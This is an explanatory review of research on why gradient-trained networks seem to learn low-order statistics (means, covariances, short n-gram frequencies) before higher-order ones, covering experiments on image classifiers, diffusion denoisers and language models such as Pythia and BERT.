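# Why gradient descent may learn low-order statistics first: candidate mechanisms and the evidence for them

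## Moments, cumulants and what it means to learn them in order

Gradient descent is the procedure by which nearly all neural networks learn. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a body of data, and the gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction,

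w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where η is the step size, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, typically many thousands of times. Most training runs estimate each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and this noisier version goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The final loss measures how well a network performs, but not which regularities in the data it relies on or when in training it came to rely on them. Experiments on image classifiers, language models and image generators suggest that these networks learn averages and pairwise correlations before correlations among three or more variables. Why this happens is an open question with several partial answers, and stating it precisely requires a little statistics.

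### Moments and cumulants

Each input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of d pixels, and E[·] denotes an average over the data. A moment of order k is the average of a product of k coordinates, with repeats allowed. The mean E[xᵢ] is a moment of order 1, and E[xᵢxⱼ] is a moment of order 2.

Higher moments partly repeat the lower ones. If two pixels are bright in most images, the average of their product is large even when they vary independently of each other. The covariance, E[xᵢxⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ], takes that contribution out, so that it is positive only if the two pixels tend to be brighter than usual in the same images. Cumulants extend this subtraction to every order. The cumulant of order k is the part of the order-k correlation that lower orders do not already imply: the mean at order 1, the covariance at order 2, and at order 3

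E[xᵢxⱼxₖ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼxₖ] − E[xⱼ]E[xᵢxₖ] − E[xₖ]E[xᵢxⱼ] + 2E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ]E[xₖ].

The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve and its many-dimensional versions), and every Gaussian cumulant above order 2 is zero. Higher-order cumulants therefore measure how data depart from a Gaussian.

A fair coin with values +1 and −1 has the same first three moments as a standard Gaussian variable. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and both are symmetric about zero, so their third moments are 0. The coin's fourth moment is 1, because (±1)⁴ = 1, while the Gaussian's is 3. For a variable with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])², which is 1 − 3 = −2 for the coin and 3 − 3 = 0 for the Gaussian.

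| Order | Moment, coin | Moment, Gaussian | Cumulant, coin | Cumulant, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

A list of draws is enough to tell the two apart, since the coin never lands on 0.3, but a method that uses only low-order averages cannot distinguish them. Any score of the form a + bx + cx² has average a + c for both the coin and the Gaussian, whatever the coefficients, and adding a cubic term doesn't change this. To separate them, the score needs a term in x⁴ or some other function that contains one.

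Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, turned this comparison into a learning task. Inputs in one class are Gaussian in all d directions, while inputs in the other are Gaussian in all but one hidden direction, where each value mixes a non-Gaussian variable such as the coin with Gaussian noise. The researchers rescaled the second class to match the first's covariance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, detects no difference between the classes, and neither does a linear neural network.

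Low-order moments can miss correlations among several variables in the same way. In a simple example, three coordinates each equal +1 or −1, and a triple belongs to class A if their product is +1 and to class B if it is −1. Within either class, every coordinate averages zero and every pair is uncorrelated. The classes differ only in the third-order moment, which is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. Photographs also contain a lot of structure beyond order 2, though it is less tidy. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe images as regions of slowly varying brightness with sharp transitions at the edges of objects. They argue that the data sets on which image classifiers succeed have non-Gaussian correlations among groups of more than two pixels, and that an explanation of why the classifiers generalise has to start from that structure.

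The number of separate statistics grows quickly with order. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and so 3,072 means, about 4.7 million distinct second-order entries and about 4.8 billion third-order ones. Experiments also cannot fully isolate each order. Sampling from a Gaussian produces data with a chosen mean and covariance and no higher-order cumulants, but there is no equivalent for order 3, because no distribution has cumulants that are all zero beyond some finite order above 2 unless they are already zero beyond order 2.

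A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens have no numerical value to average, as pixels have brightness, but one can represent each position as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the entry for its token. The average of an entry is then the frequency of that token, and the average of the product of two entries from adjacent positions is the frequency of that pair. The frequency of an n-gram, a sequence of n adjacent tokens, is a statistic of order n. "Low-order statistics" therefore refers to the means and covariances of the inputs for images, and to single-token and adjacent-pair frequencies for text.

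### The distributional simplicity bias

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named the observed order the distributional simplicity bias and proposed a general version of it. They conjectured that a parametric model trained with SGD on a classification task tells its inputs apart "using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses".

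The statistics are computed separately for each class. Images of cats and ships differ at order 1 in their average image, and at order 2 in how pixels vary together within each class. The wording covers only classification, but later work extended the idea to models that predict the next token. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) extended it to networks that learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones. A denoiser has no classes to separate, so the relevant statistics are those of the whole data set.

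"Using" a statistic also needs a definition, because the data contain statistics of every order from the first training step. The working test is behavioural and does not assume that the network stores, say, a covariance matrix. Researchers build clones, synthetic data sets that match chosen statistics of the real data and lack or only approximate the rest, and check how long a network's performance stays the same when a clone replaces the real data. As long as it does, the extra structure in the real data makes no measurable difference to performance.

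The conjecture allows networks to learn higher-order cumulants later in training, and these matter a great deal to the finished classifier. When Refinetti and colleagues removed them from the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, according to Székely and colleagues.

### Four meanings of "simple"

The literature on simplicity in neural networks is older and larger than the work on this conjecture, and much of it is about something else. Researchers use the word "simplicity" for at least four different claims.

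In this conjecture, "low order" describes statistics of the training distribution, and the question is which of them account for the network's behaviour at a given point in training.

Low frequency is a property of the function the network computes. One can write a function as a sum of waves, and a low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes. Spectral bias is the tendency to fit the slow waves before the fast ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on the study of training, point out that spectral bias and the idea that networks learn low-order statistics first both concern the order of learning, but neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

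A third usage counts effective units. A network with a thousand hidden neurons may behave for a while as though it had two, if all thousand weight vectors point along just two directions. The closest classical result that Refinetti and colleagues cite is for linear networks, which have no non-linear step between their layers. When these networks start from small weights, they learn the most relevant directions of the target first.

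Simplicity can also be measured by description length, the number of bits it takes to specify the function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a two-part code, in which one part describes the rule and the other describes the data given the rule. With few examples, a crude shortcut gives the shorter total description, but with more examples a complicated rule saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the rule. This also gives a progression from simple to complex, but it occurs as the data set grows, whereas the conjecture of Refinetti and colleagues is about steps within a training run. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), in the same tradition, describes a preference for simple functions that networks have even before training begins.

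A rule with a short description is not necessarily low order. The rule for the three-coordinate example above, "multiply the three numbers", is very short, yet means and covariances are useless for it.

Refinetti and colleagues show a separation in the other direction with a perceptron, a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. Each input belongs to one of two classes. Its first two coordinates are drawn from its class's rectangle in the plane, and the rest are Gaussian noise. A straight line parallel to one of the axes separates the two rectangles perfectly.

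Early in training, the neuron's weight vector lines up with the difference between the two class means. It then turns towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects the difference in means for the covariance within each class and so classifies more accurately. Finally, the fourth-order cumulants turn it further, towards the perfect separator. Throughout training, the boundary in the plane remains a straight line and only rotates. The derivation is part of the theory of the first updates.

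So the statistics behind the classifier went from order 1 to order 2 to order 4, while the class of function stayed the same and the number of units stayed at one. Several experiments show that networks begin with nearly linear functions and end with strongly nonlinear ones, but these results are therefore not by themselves evidence about the order of the statistics. Refinetti and colleagues also caution that the two ideas are related but one does not directly imply the other.

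### What there is to explain

The ordering appears within a single training run, so an explanation has to account for it there. A theorem about which functions are common among networks, or which solution a network finally reaches, could be correct and still not explain why a network at step 500 has learned covariances but not fourth-order cumulants. It may help that the ordering also appears when the amount of data varies. Refinetti and colleagues found that a perceptron trained on few samples did no better on the real rectangles than one trained on a Gaussian imitation of them, and did better only with more samples.

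The explanation must also account for both the order and the pace of learning on real data. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, trained a two-layer network on a synthetic task with separate signals in the mean, the covariance and the higher cumulants. The network learned them in that order, with long plateaus in the test error between them. On CIFAR-10, the network moved smoothly and quickly from the Gaussian part of the data to the rest, with no plateau. A mechanism that makes learning higher orders very slow would therefore explain the order but not the pace on real images, unless something else speeds up that learning.

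Any explanation of this ordering also has to work across architectures. Refinetti and colleagues found the ordering on CIFAR-10 in a two-layer network, three convolutional networks of different depths and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions. They also found it in a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, which therefore started with large, strongly correlated weights. This result is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on small random initial weights. For language models, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that predictions correlate first with the frequencies of single tokens, soon afterwards with those of pairs, and then with those of triples.

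Four of the candidate mechanisms are theories of the training process. First, the early updates may depend almost entirely on means and covariances, because the first terms of a series expansion approximate a network well near its starting weights, and those terms contain only low moments. Second, higher-order directions may give a randomly initialised neuron a much weaker signal, so it needs far more samples to find them. The single neuron that Bardone and Goldt analysed needs roughly d log² d samples to find a direction in the covariance and d³ to find one in the fourth-order cumulant, if each appears alone. Third, spectral bias may produce the ordering indirectly, if the slowly varying functions that networks fit first are the ones that depend on low-order statistics. Fourth, small initial weights may carry training past a series of saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the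 loss can still fall, and the network may learn one new direction each time it leaves one.

Other explanations do not depend on gradient descent. Most settings of a network's weights may correspond to simple functions, in which case many training methods would find those functions. Learning may favour simple rules whenever data are scarce because those rules have the shortest descriptions, as in the account of Marty and colleagues. The bias may also come from the data. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that low-order statistics and slow waves describe those patterns well because of nature or the way people collect data.

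## Tests on image classifiers and image generators

Researchers test which statistics a network uses at a given training step by changing either its training data or its test data. In both kinds of experiment, means and covariances account for much of the early behaviour of image classifiers and denoisers. The experiments differ in how directly they show this and in which orders of statistics they can separate.

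### Training on clones, testing on photographs

Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, from the same initial weights on CIFAR-10 and on three clones of the dataset. They tested each copy on real CIFAR-10 photographs throughout training to see how long the copies trained on clones stayed as accurate as the one trained on photographs.

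The simplest clone is a Gaussian mixture. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the mean and covariance of the images in each of the ten classes and drew new images from it. The second clone comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The third, cifar5m, contains images that Nakkiran and colleagues had sampled from a diffusion model and labelled with a separate classifier.

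| Clone | Source of the images | Steps for which accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class, with that class's mean and covariance | about 50 |
| GAN images | One GAN per class | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m | A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 | about 2,000 |

A Gaussian is good enough for only a very short part of training. At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover 6,400 photographs, about an eighth of the training set, and 2,000 steps are only about five of the run's 200 passes through the data. The very beginning of each match is also not very informative, because every network starts near the chance accuracy of 10 per cent whatever it trains on.

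Only the Gaussian comparison cleanly tests the order of the statistics, and it does so only at order 2. Because no distribution has cumulants that stop at order 3, Refinetti and colleagues used image generators for the other clones. Generated images have cumulants of every order, some closer to the real ones than others. When the ResNet18 trained on photographs starts to outperform the one trained on Gaussian samples, something beyond the covariance has become useful. When it starts to outperform the one trained on GAN images, something that those images lack or distort has become useful, which could be a cumulant of order 3 or of order 10. The last two rows of the table therefore rank clones by realism rather than by order.

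The researchers checked the low-order statistics of the GAN images. Ordinary GANs produced attractive pictures with the wrong covariance and sometimes even the wrong mean, so they switched to a Wasserstein GAN, whose means and covariances approached those of CIFAR-10 during training. The Gaussian clone is also imperfect, because the researchers fitted it one colour channel at a time and clipped values outside the range 0 to 255. If they also sampled the channels independently, the clone lacks the covariances between red, green and blue, and a clone that included them might match for somewhat longer than 50 steps.

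The accuracy curves for the GAN images and cifar5m stay together long after both leave the Gaussian curve. The third- and fourth-order cumulants of these two clones presumably differ from each other and from those of CIFAR-10, so the curves should separate much sooner if the network started to use all third-order cumulants at once. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only a part of each cumulant matters at that stage, for example the part that a few directions in the data can account for. This seems likely from size alone, since there are billions of third-order entries.

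The Gaussian match might also end because each class consists of several groups of images, which the network starts to use. To test this, the researchers merged CIFAR-10 into two classes, one of cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses and the other of planes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. They then trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on two Gaussian clones of the merged data. One clone had a single Gaussian for each merged class, and the other had five, one for each original class. Both matched training on photographs for the same number of steps, although the more detailed clone gave better final accuracy. A mixture of five Gaussians is not itself Gaussian, so the more detailed clone had higher-order cumulants within each merged class, but these evidently weren't the ones that the network trained on photographs had begun to use.

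Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in the other architectures they tried, including a pretrained ResNet18, but how well each clone substituted for the real images depended on the network. A two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons, working on greyscale images, ended up more accurate on CIFAR-10 after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on the GAN images, while LeNet did better with the GAN images. The researchers conclude that a simple fully connected network gains more from precise means and covariances than from the higher-order cumulants that a GAN's convolutions produce.

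CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in the same image format, gave a weaker result. Training 100 GANs was not feasible, so the researchers made only a Gaussian clone. The two curves again matched at the start of training for the two-layer network and LeNet, but they separated very early for deeper networks. Deeper networks may learn statistics beyond the covariance almost at once on this task. The clone may also be inaccurate, because each class has only 500 training images, fewer than the 1,024 pixels in a single colour channel, which is too few to estimate the covariance well. A more accurate clone of CIFAR-100 would help to distinguish these explanations.

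### Editing the test images

The clone experiments compare separately trained networks only by their accuracy, and equal accuracy does not prove that two networks compute the same thing. Two networks can each classify 40 per cent of photographs correctly but be right about different ones, or right about the same ones for different reasons. Refinetti and colleagues themselves call for finer measures. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the set-up by training networks on real photographs and testing them during training on images with altered statistics.

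They argue that a network which uses only statistics up to order k should satisfy two criteria. Grafting the statistics of class B up to order k onto images of class A should make the network classify those images as B. Deleting the information in the higher-order statistics should not hurt its performance.

Grafting requires a rule for editing images. Let m₁ and Σ₁ be the mean and covariance matrix of the original class, m₂ and Σ₂ those of the target class, and S the symmetric matrix square root of Σ₁, so that S·S = Σ₁. The edited image is

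T(x) = M(x − m₁) + m₂, where M = S⁻¹ √(S Σ₂ S) S⁻¹.

For a single pixel, M is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. The map subtracts the old mean, multiplies the result by M and adds the new mean. For many pixels, M also mixes them and satisfies M Σ₁ M = Σ₂. Among maps that give the images the new mean and covariance, this one moves them the least in average squared distance, so it is called the optimal transport map. This holds even if the images are not Gaussian.

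The map applies the same linear formula to every image of a class, so it does not replace one object with another. If it edits aeroplanes to match frogs, for example, the edited images together have the average colours and pairwise correlations of the frog class, but each is still a transformed photograph of an aeroplane. The higher-order cumulants also change, because M acts on each of their indices, but in general they do not match those of the frog class.

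Belrose and colleagues made a first-order edit using quantile normalisation, which replaces each pixel's value with the value of the same rank among the target class's values at that position. This changes each pixel's whole distribution, not only its mean. It leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact, and an edited photograph of a dog still clearly shows a dog.

The researchers trained recent networks, mainly the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, for 2¹⁶ (65,536) steps and scored each prediction against the target class. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10 per cent, and a network unaffected by the edit would score far less because it would still predict the original class. On CIFAR-10, every network scored well above 10 per cent for part of its training. ConvNeXt peaked at over 40 per cent on images with second-order edits after 2¹⁰ (1,024) steps.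 For quantile normalisation, the peak came at about 2⁹ (512) steps.

This is stronger evidence than a match between two accuracy curves, because the edited picture still contains the shapes of its original class, yet the network often assigns it to the class whose mean and covariance the picture now has. The network doesn't always do so, probably partly because networks at this stage also misclassify many unedited photographs. Higher-order structure may also already have some influence.

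Belrose and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to delete higher-order information. Among all distributions with the chosen statistics, they took the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least further structure. When only the mean and covariance are fixed, this is a Gaussian. Gaussian samples can have pixel values outside the possible range, and a network could respond to that alone, so the researchers also produced samples that stay within the range. The maximum-entropy distribution within that range has no known formula in many dimensions, so they used gradient-based optimisation to find a set of images with the right statistics and an estimated entropy as high as possible.

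The researchers also used the same procedure to match third-order moments. It avoids the problem that stopped the clone hierarchy at order 2 by defining deletion more loosely. The third-order samples have cumulants above order 3, but ideally only those that follow from the first three orders and the limits on pixel values. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, a full table of third-order statistics would occupy nearly eight terabytes, so the researchers had to match it slice by slice. This took 36 hours of computation, compared with about 65 seconds for the second-order samples. For first-order samples, they drew each pixel independently from its own distribution within the class.

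Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on the first-order samples than on the Gaussian samples, and it peaked later still on second-order samples within the pixel range. The CIFAR-10 samples look nothing like the objects in their classes, so a network that classifies them above chance must be responding to the statistics that the researchers retained. Early in training, some networks were more accurate on images of independent pixels than on real photographs. This is plausibly because independent deviations largely cancel out over thousands of pixels, while those in a photograph are correlated and can hide a small difference between class means.

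Later in training the networks lost much of this sensitivity, and their accuracy on the altered images often fell below chance. They may still have been using means and covariances, however. In a real photograph of a frog, the low-order and higher-order statistics both indicate a frog. Grafting makes them indicate different classes, and deletion removes one of them. A network that relies on both could fail on either kind of altered image and still use covariances when it classifies photographs.

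The strength of the pattern depended much more on the data than on the size of the network. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), accuracy on the altered images declined only modestly. Belrose and colleagues think this is because means and covariances alone are enough to produce realistic-looking samples of these images. On SVHN (photographed house numbers), no network exceeded chance on first-order samples. They hypothesize that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that class means barely distinguish one digit from another. If so, the first stage is missing because first-order statistics are of little use for the task.

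Belrose and colleagues built CIFARNet, a data set of 200,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. The learning curves had the same overall form as on CIFAR-10, but the networks reached somewhat lower peaks on second-order samples. The researchers suggest that networks may start using higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels. Theories in which higher-order learning becomes harder as the number of pixels grows suggest the opposite. In the single neuron that Bardone and Goldt analysed, for example, the gap between covariances and fourth-order cumulants widens with dimension. The evidence from CIFARNet is thin because the two data sets differ in more than resolution, and the height of a peak does not measure timing.

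### Swapping phases between textures

The optimal transport map transforms the higher orders along with the covariance. Textures allow a cleaner separation of the two. One can write an image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement between them. It is then a sum of cosines of that displacement, one for each wave, weighted by the wave's average squared amplitude. The phases do not appear in this sum and affect only higher-order correlations.

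Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the classes, so that a cotton patch kept cotton amplitudes but had lace phases. After an initial period without progress, the network did about equally well on both sets, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, so the phases had begun to affect its answers.

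This test separates order 2 from all higher orders within a single trained network, but it does not separate order 3 from order 4. It also assumes that the statistics are roughly the same across the picture, which is fair for cloth but less so for photographs with an object in the middle. The result is not an instance of spectral bias, because the waves here make up the images rather than the network's function, and the researchers compared amplitudes with phases at all frequencies together instead of comparing slow waves with fast ones.

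### Denoising photographs and Gaussian samples

Bardone and colleagues also experimented with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in such models, to predict the noise added to greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They fitted the clones to the whole collection rather than to each class. Both clones are Gaussians with the same mean as the photographs. One has uncorrelated pixels with unit variance, and the other has the same covariance as the photographs.

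The network trained only on photographs, and the researchers measured its error on photographs and on both clones during training. At first the error was the same on all three. The error then stopped falling on the clone without correlations but continued to fall on the photographs and the clone with the right covariance. These two errors remained equal for about the first 1,000 steps, after which the network did better on the photographs. The errors are averages over three sets of starting weights.

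If the network's output at each noise level were a linear function of the noisy image plus a constant, its average squared error would be exactly the same for the photographs and the matched Gaussian. The noisy image is x = e⁻ᵗx₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) z, where x₀ is the clean image, z is Gaussian noise and t sets the noise level. For an output Bx + c, the squared error contains products of at most two pixel values. Its average therefore depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, which are the same for both datasets, whatever B and c are.

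A denoiser therefore passes this test as long as it computes a nearly linear function. The match shows that higher-order structure does not yet affect the error, but it does not reliably distinguish reliance on low-order statistics from a preference for linear functions. The two were distinct in the perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues, but they coincide here in the early phase. The calculation does not apply directly to the classifiers, because accuracy is not an average of a quadratic function of the pixels.

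Bardone and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 photographs of faces from CelebA, reduced to 80 by 80 greyscale pixels. The order of learning was the same. The curves, averaged over only two sets of starting weights, were noisier, which the researchers attribute to the learning rate.

Other work on image generators has found that they learn local features before global ones. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, generated 10,000 images at each of several points in training, passed these and real ImageNet images through a pretrained ResNet18, and compared the activations layer by layer. The generated images came to resemble real ones first in the early layers, which respond to local features, and later in the deeper layers, which respond to more global ones. Spatial scale is different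 from statistical order. For example, a sharp edge within a small patch is local but involves correlations among many pixels, and a tendency for distant parts of a picture to be bright together is global but pairwise. A network could learn both local features before global ones and low-order statistics before high-order ones, but evidence for one pattern is not evidence for the other.

### Timing and cause

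The order of events can be compared across these experiments, but the step counts cannot, because they measure different things and the training methods differed. Two accuracy curves of a ResNet18 stayed together for 50 steps, while ConvNeXt was most sensitive to an edit at 1,024 steps. Refinetti and colleagues used SGD. Belrose and colleagues used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so both of their peaks fell within this warm-up period. The U-Net was trained with Adam, which is similar to AdamW.

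The matching, grafting and deletion experiments also don't isolate a cause. They show when a network's behaviour starts to depend on higher-order structure, but their curves could look the same whether the first gradients contain only low moments, higher-order directions give a weak signal, or, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, networks favour frequent patterns.

The covariance of the images can speed up the learning of higher-order structure even when it carries no information about the class. Ricci and colleagues also trained networks to tell cotton from lace in texture patches where only the phases distinguished the two classes. Learning began much later when they made all amplitudes equal than when both classes shared the natural amplitudes of one of them.

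## Tests on language models during training

Statistics beyond order 2 are easier to study in text than in photographs. Researchers count n-grams in a corpus and sample each new token based on the few tokens before it. This produces text with chosen pair, triple or quadruple frequencies and as little further structure as possible. Experiments with such text, and with models' predictions on ordinary sentences, support the view that models learn single-token frequencies first, then pairs, then longer patterns. Some possible explanations for this order apply to text but not to photographs.

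### N-gram frequencies as moments

Belrose and colleagues proved that, in the zero-and-one encoding of tokens described earlier, n-gram statistics are exactly the moments at every order. For example, if the vocabulary is "tea" and "milk", each position in a sequence becomes two numbers, (1, 0) for "tea" and (0, 1) for "milk", so the sequence "tea milk" becomes x = (1, 0, 0, 1). Across sequences of length two, the product x₁x₄ is 1 when "tea" comes first and "milk" second, and 0 otherwise, so its mean, E[x₁x₄], is the probability of that pair. Repeating a coordinate doesn't change a product, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The moments are therefore exactly the probabilities that certain tokens occupy certain positions. The positions need not be adjacent, although the experiments used only adjacent tokens to save memory.

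A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This step is linear, so if two bodies of text have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k.

Like other moments, pair frequencies partly repeat what single-token frequencies already imply. Suppose "tea milk" and "milk tea" each have probability 0.4, and "tea tea" and "milk milk" each have 0.1. Both tokens then have frequency 0.5 in both positions. Independent tokens would produce "tea milk" with probability 0.25, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. For predictions, logarithms are more convenient:

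log p(milk | tea) = log p(milk) + log [ p(tea, milk) / (p(tea) p(milk)) ].

In bits, this is −0.32 = −1 + 0.68. The last term, the pointwise mutual information, is the correction that the pair's frequency adds to a prediction based on single-token frequencies. A prediction from two preceding tokens has one more such term.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applied this decomposition to probes, regressions used to recover a quantity from a model's internal activations. Single-token log-probabilities were the easiest to recover. The pure higher-order terms were much harder to recover than the conditional probabilities that contain them, especially for triples. A model's predictions can therefore correlate with triple probabilities largely because both reflect single tokens and pairs.

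### Pythia models on sampled text

Pythia is a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile, a large text corpus, and published their weights at many points in training. Belrose and colleagues used these models to apply the deletion test from the image experiments to text. They counted single tokens and pairs across the Pile, and triples and quadruples in part of it. They then sampled sequences of 2,049 tokens from the resulting n-gram models and measured how well each saved version of Pythia predicted them.

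The lowest average loss any predictor can achieve is 2.89 bits per byte of text on samples from the single-token distribution and 2.04 on samples from the pair distribution. These figures are the entropies of the two distributions. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.89 on both kinds of text, because their token frequencies are the same. Using the preceding token as well can therefore lower the loss on text from the pair distribution by up to 0.85 bits per byte.

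On single-token and pair text, the loss fell steeply to a trough between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The trough came earlier for single-token text than for pair text. Changing the random seed made very little difference, and in two small models a longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change the shape of the curves. The loss on triple and quadruple text never rose, though on triple text it levelled off at about the time the loss on single-token and pair text was rising.

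The initial fall and the rise fit the pattern from image classifiers. A network that has begun to use longer contexts relies on structure that the sampled text lacks, so its predictions on that text get worse. The second fall has no counterpart in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up regularities from the text it is processing.

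Early in training, the largest model's loss was about the same at every position in a sequence. By step 1,000 it had begun to fall from earlier to later positions in the single-token sequences, and after step 8,000 it did so in the pair sequences as well, so the model's predictions were improving with more context. This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, but a known mechanism could produce this pattern. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) proves that a transformer with two attention layers can compute pair statistics from its own input. The first layer records which token preceded each position. The second finds the earlier positions whose predecessor matches the current token and collects the tokens that occurred there.

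A low loss late in training could therefore mean that the model has kept the Pile's pair frequencies in its weights, that it is estimating frequencies from the current sequence, or that it recognises scrambled text and falls back on stored frequencies. Only the part of the curve up to about step 1,000 is clear evidence of the order in which the model learned statistics of its training data. In the smallest models, the loss rose again towards the end of training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models lack the capacity to retain the low-order statistics alongside features learned later.

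### Predictions on ordinary text

Researchers can also compare a model's predictions on real sentences with those of n-gram models, which avoids the problem of unnatural input. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, followed four networks through training. Two were transformers, which use attention to move information between positions. Of these, GPT-2 predicts the next token, and BERT fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. All four first predicted tokens according to their frequency, then moved loosely towards pair probabilities. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, likewise report that after a few hundred updates a model's output roughly matches the token frequencies of its training text.

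Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to 1,418 saved models. These included Pythia and GPT-2 models, as well as a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV) that they trained on the same text in the same order. For words in sentences absent from the training data, they correlated each model's log-probabilities with n-gram log-probabilities for n from 1 to 5. In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for n = 1 and later for each larger n. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the three architectures they trained correlated with one another at 0.93 or more.

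The correlations with short n-grams also declined as those with longer n-grams grew. They declined further in larger models but never disappeared. A regression on single-token probability, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context showed that, even late in training, the models gave frequent words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would predict.

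These curves separate neighbouring orders less well than they appear to. Most long n-grams are rare, so the researchers estimated their probabilities by backing off to shorter ones where the corpus had no match. In those cases, a "5-gram" probability is partly a lower-order probability. The regression controls for single tokens but not for pairs or triples. It shows that 5-gram probability had no positive effect of its own while the effect of token frequency was growing, which supports the contrast between order 1 and higher orders. The evidence for the steps from order 2 to 3, 4 and 5 comes from the raw correlations.

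### Clones with limited interactions

N-gram models ignore pairs of tokens with a gap between them. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built clones of text in which tokens can interact at any distance, but only a limited number can interact at once. An interaction of order k is a term in the log-probability of a sentence that depends jointly on k tokens.

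They built the clones with a simplified form of attention, called factored attention, whose weights depend on the positions of tokens but not on which tokens stand there. One layer predicts a hidden token sᵢ from the others as

p(sᵢ = a | the rest) ∝ exp( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(a, sⱼ) ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight between positions i and j, and V(a, sⱼ) scores token a alongside token sⱼ. Each visible token contributes separately, so every interaction involves two tokens, the hidden one and one other. If a second layer follows and the values between the layers are squared, products of two visible tokens appear, which gives interactions among three. Each further squaring doubles the number of visible tokens in a product. With n layers the highest order is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

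Rende and colleagues trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The models had two, four and six layers, which allowed interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33 respectively. They made the clones by starting from 620 test sequences and repeatedly using the model to propose single-token replacements, which a sampling rule accepted or rejected. They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT on the real stories and tested it on the clones.

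BERT's loss fell quickly at first and was the same on all the clones until about step 6,000. On the order-3 clone it barely changed after step 10,000, and on the order-9 clone it levelled off after about 30,000. On the order-33 clone, and on one sampled from a BERT model, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. The researchers found the same sequence on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and with a small GPT-style model, although that model's loss on the real stories fell smoothly.

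The lowest of these clones already has order 3, so the experiment doesn't test the step from single tokens to pairs. A deeper generator also fits the stories better overall, so the clones may differ in general realism, as the GAN images did, and not only in interaction order. Interaction order also differs from cumulant order, since a distribution with only pairwise interactions usually has non-zero cumulants above order 2. Rende and colleagues list as a limitation that the clones started from real sequences and may retain traces of them. But such traces would make the clones more alike, so they are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

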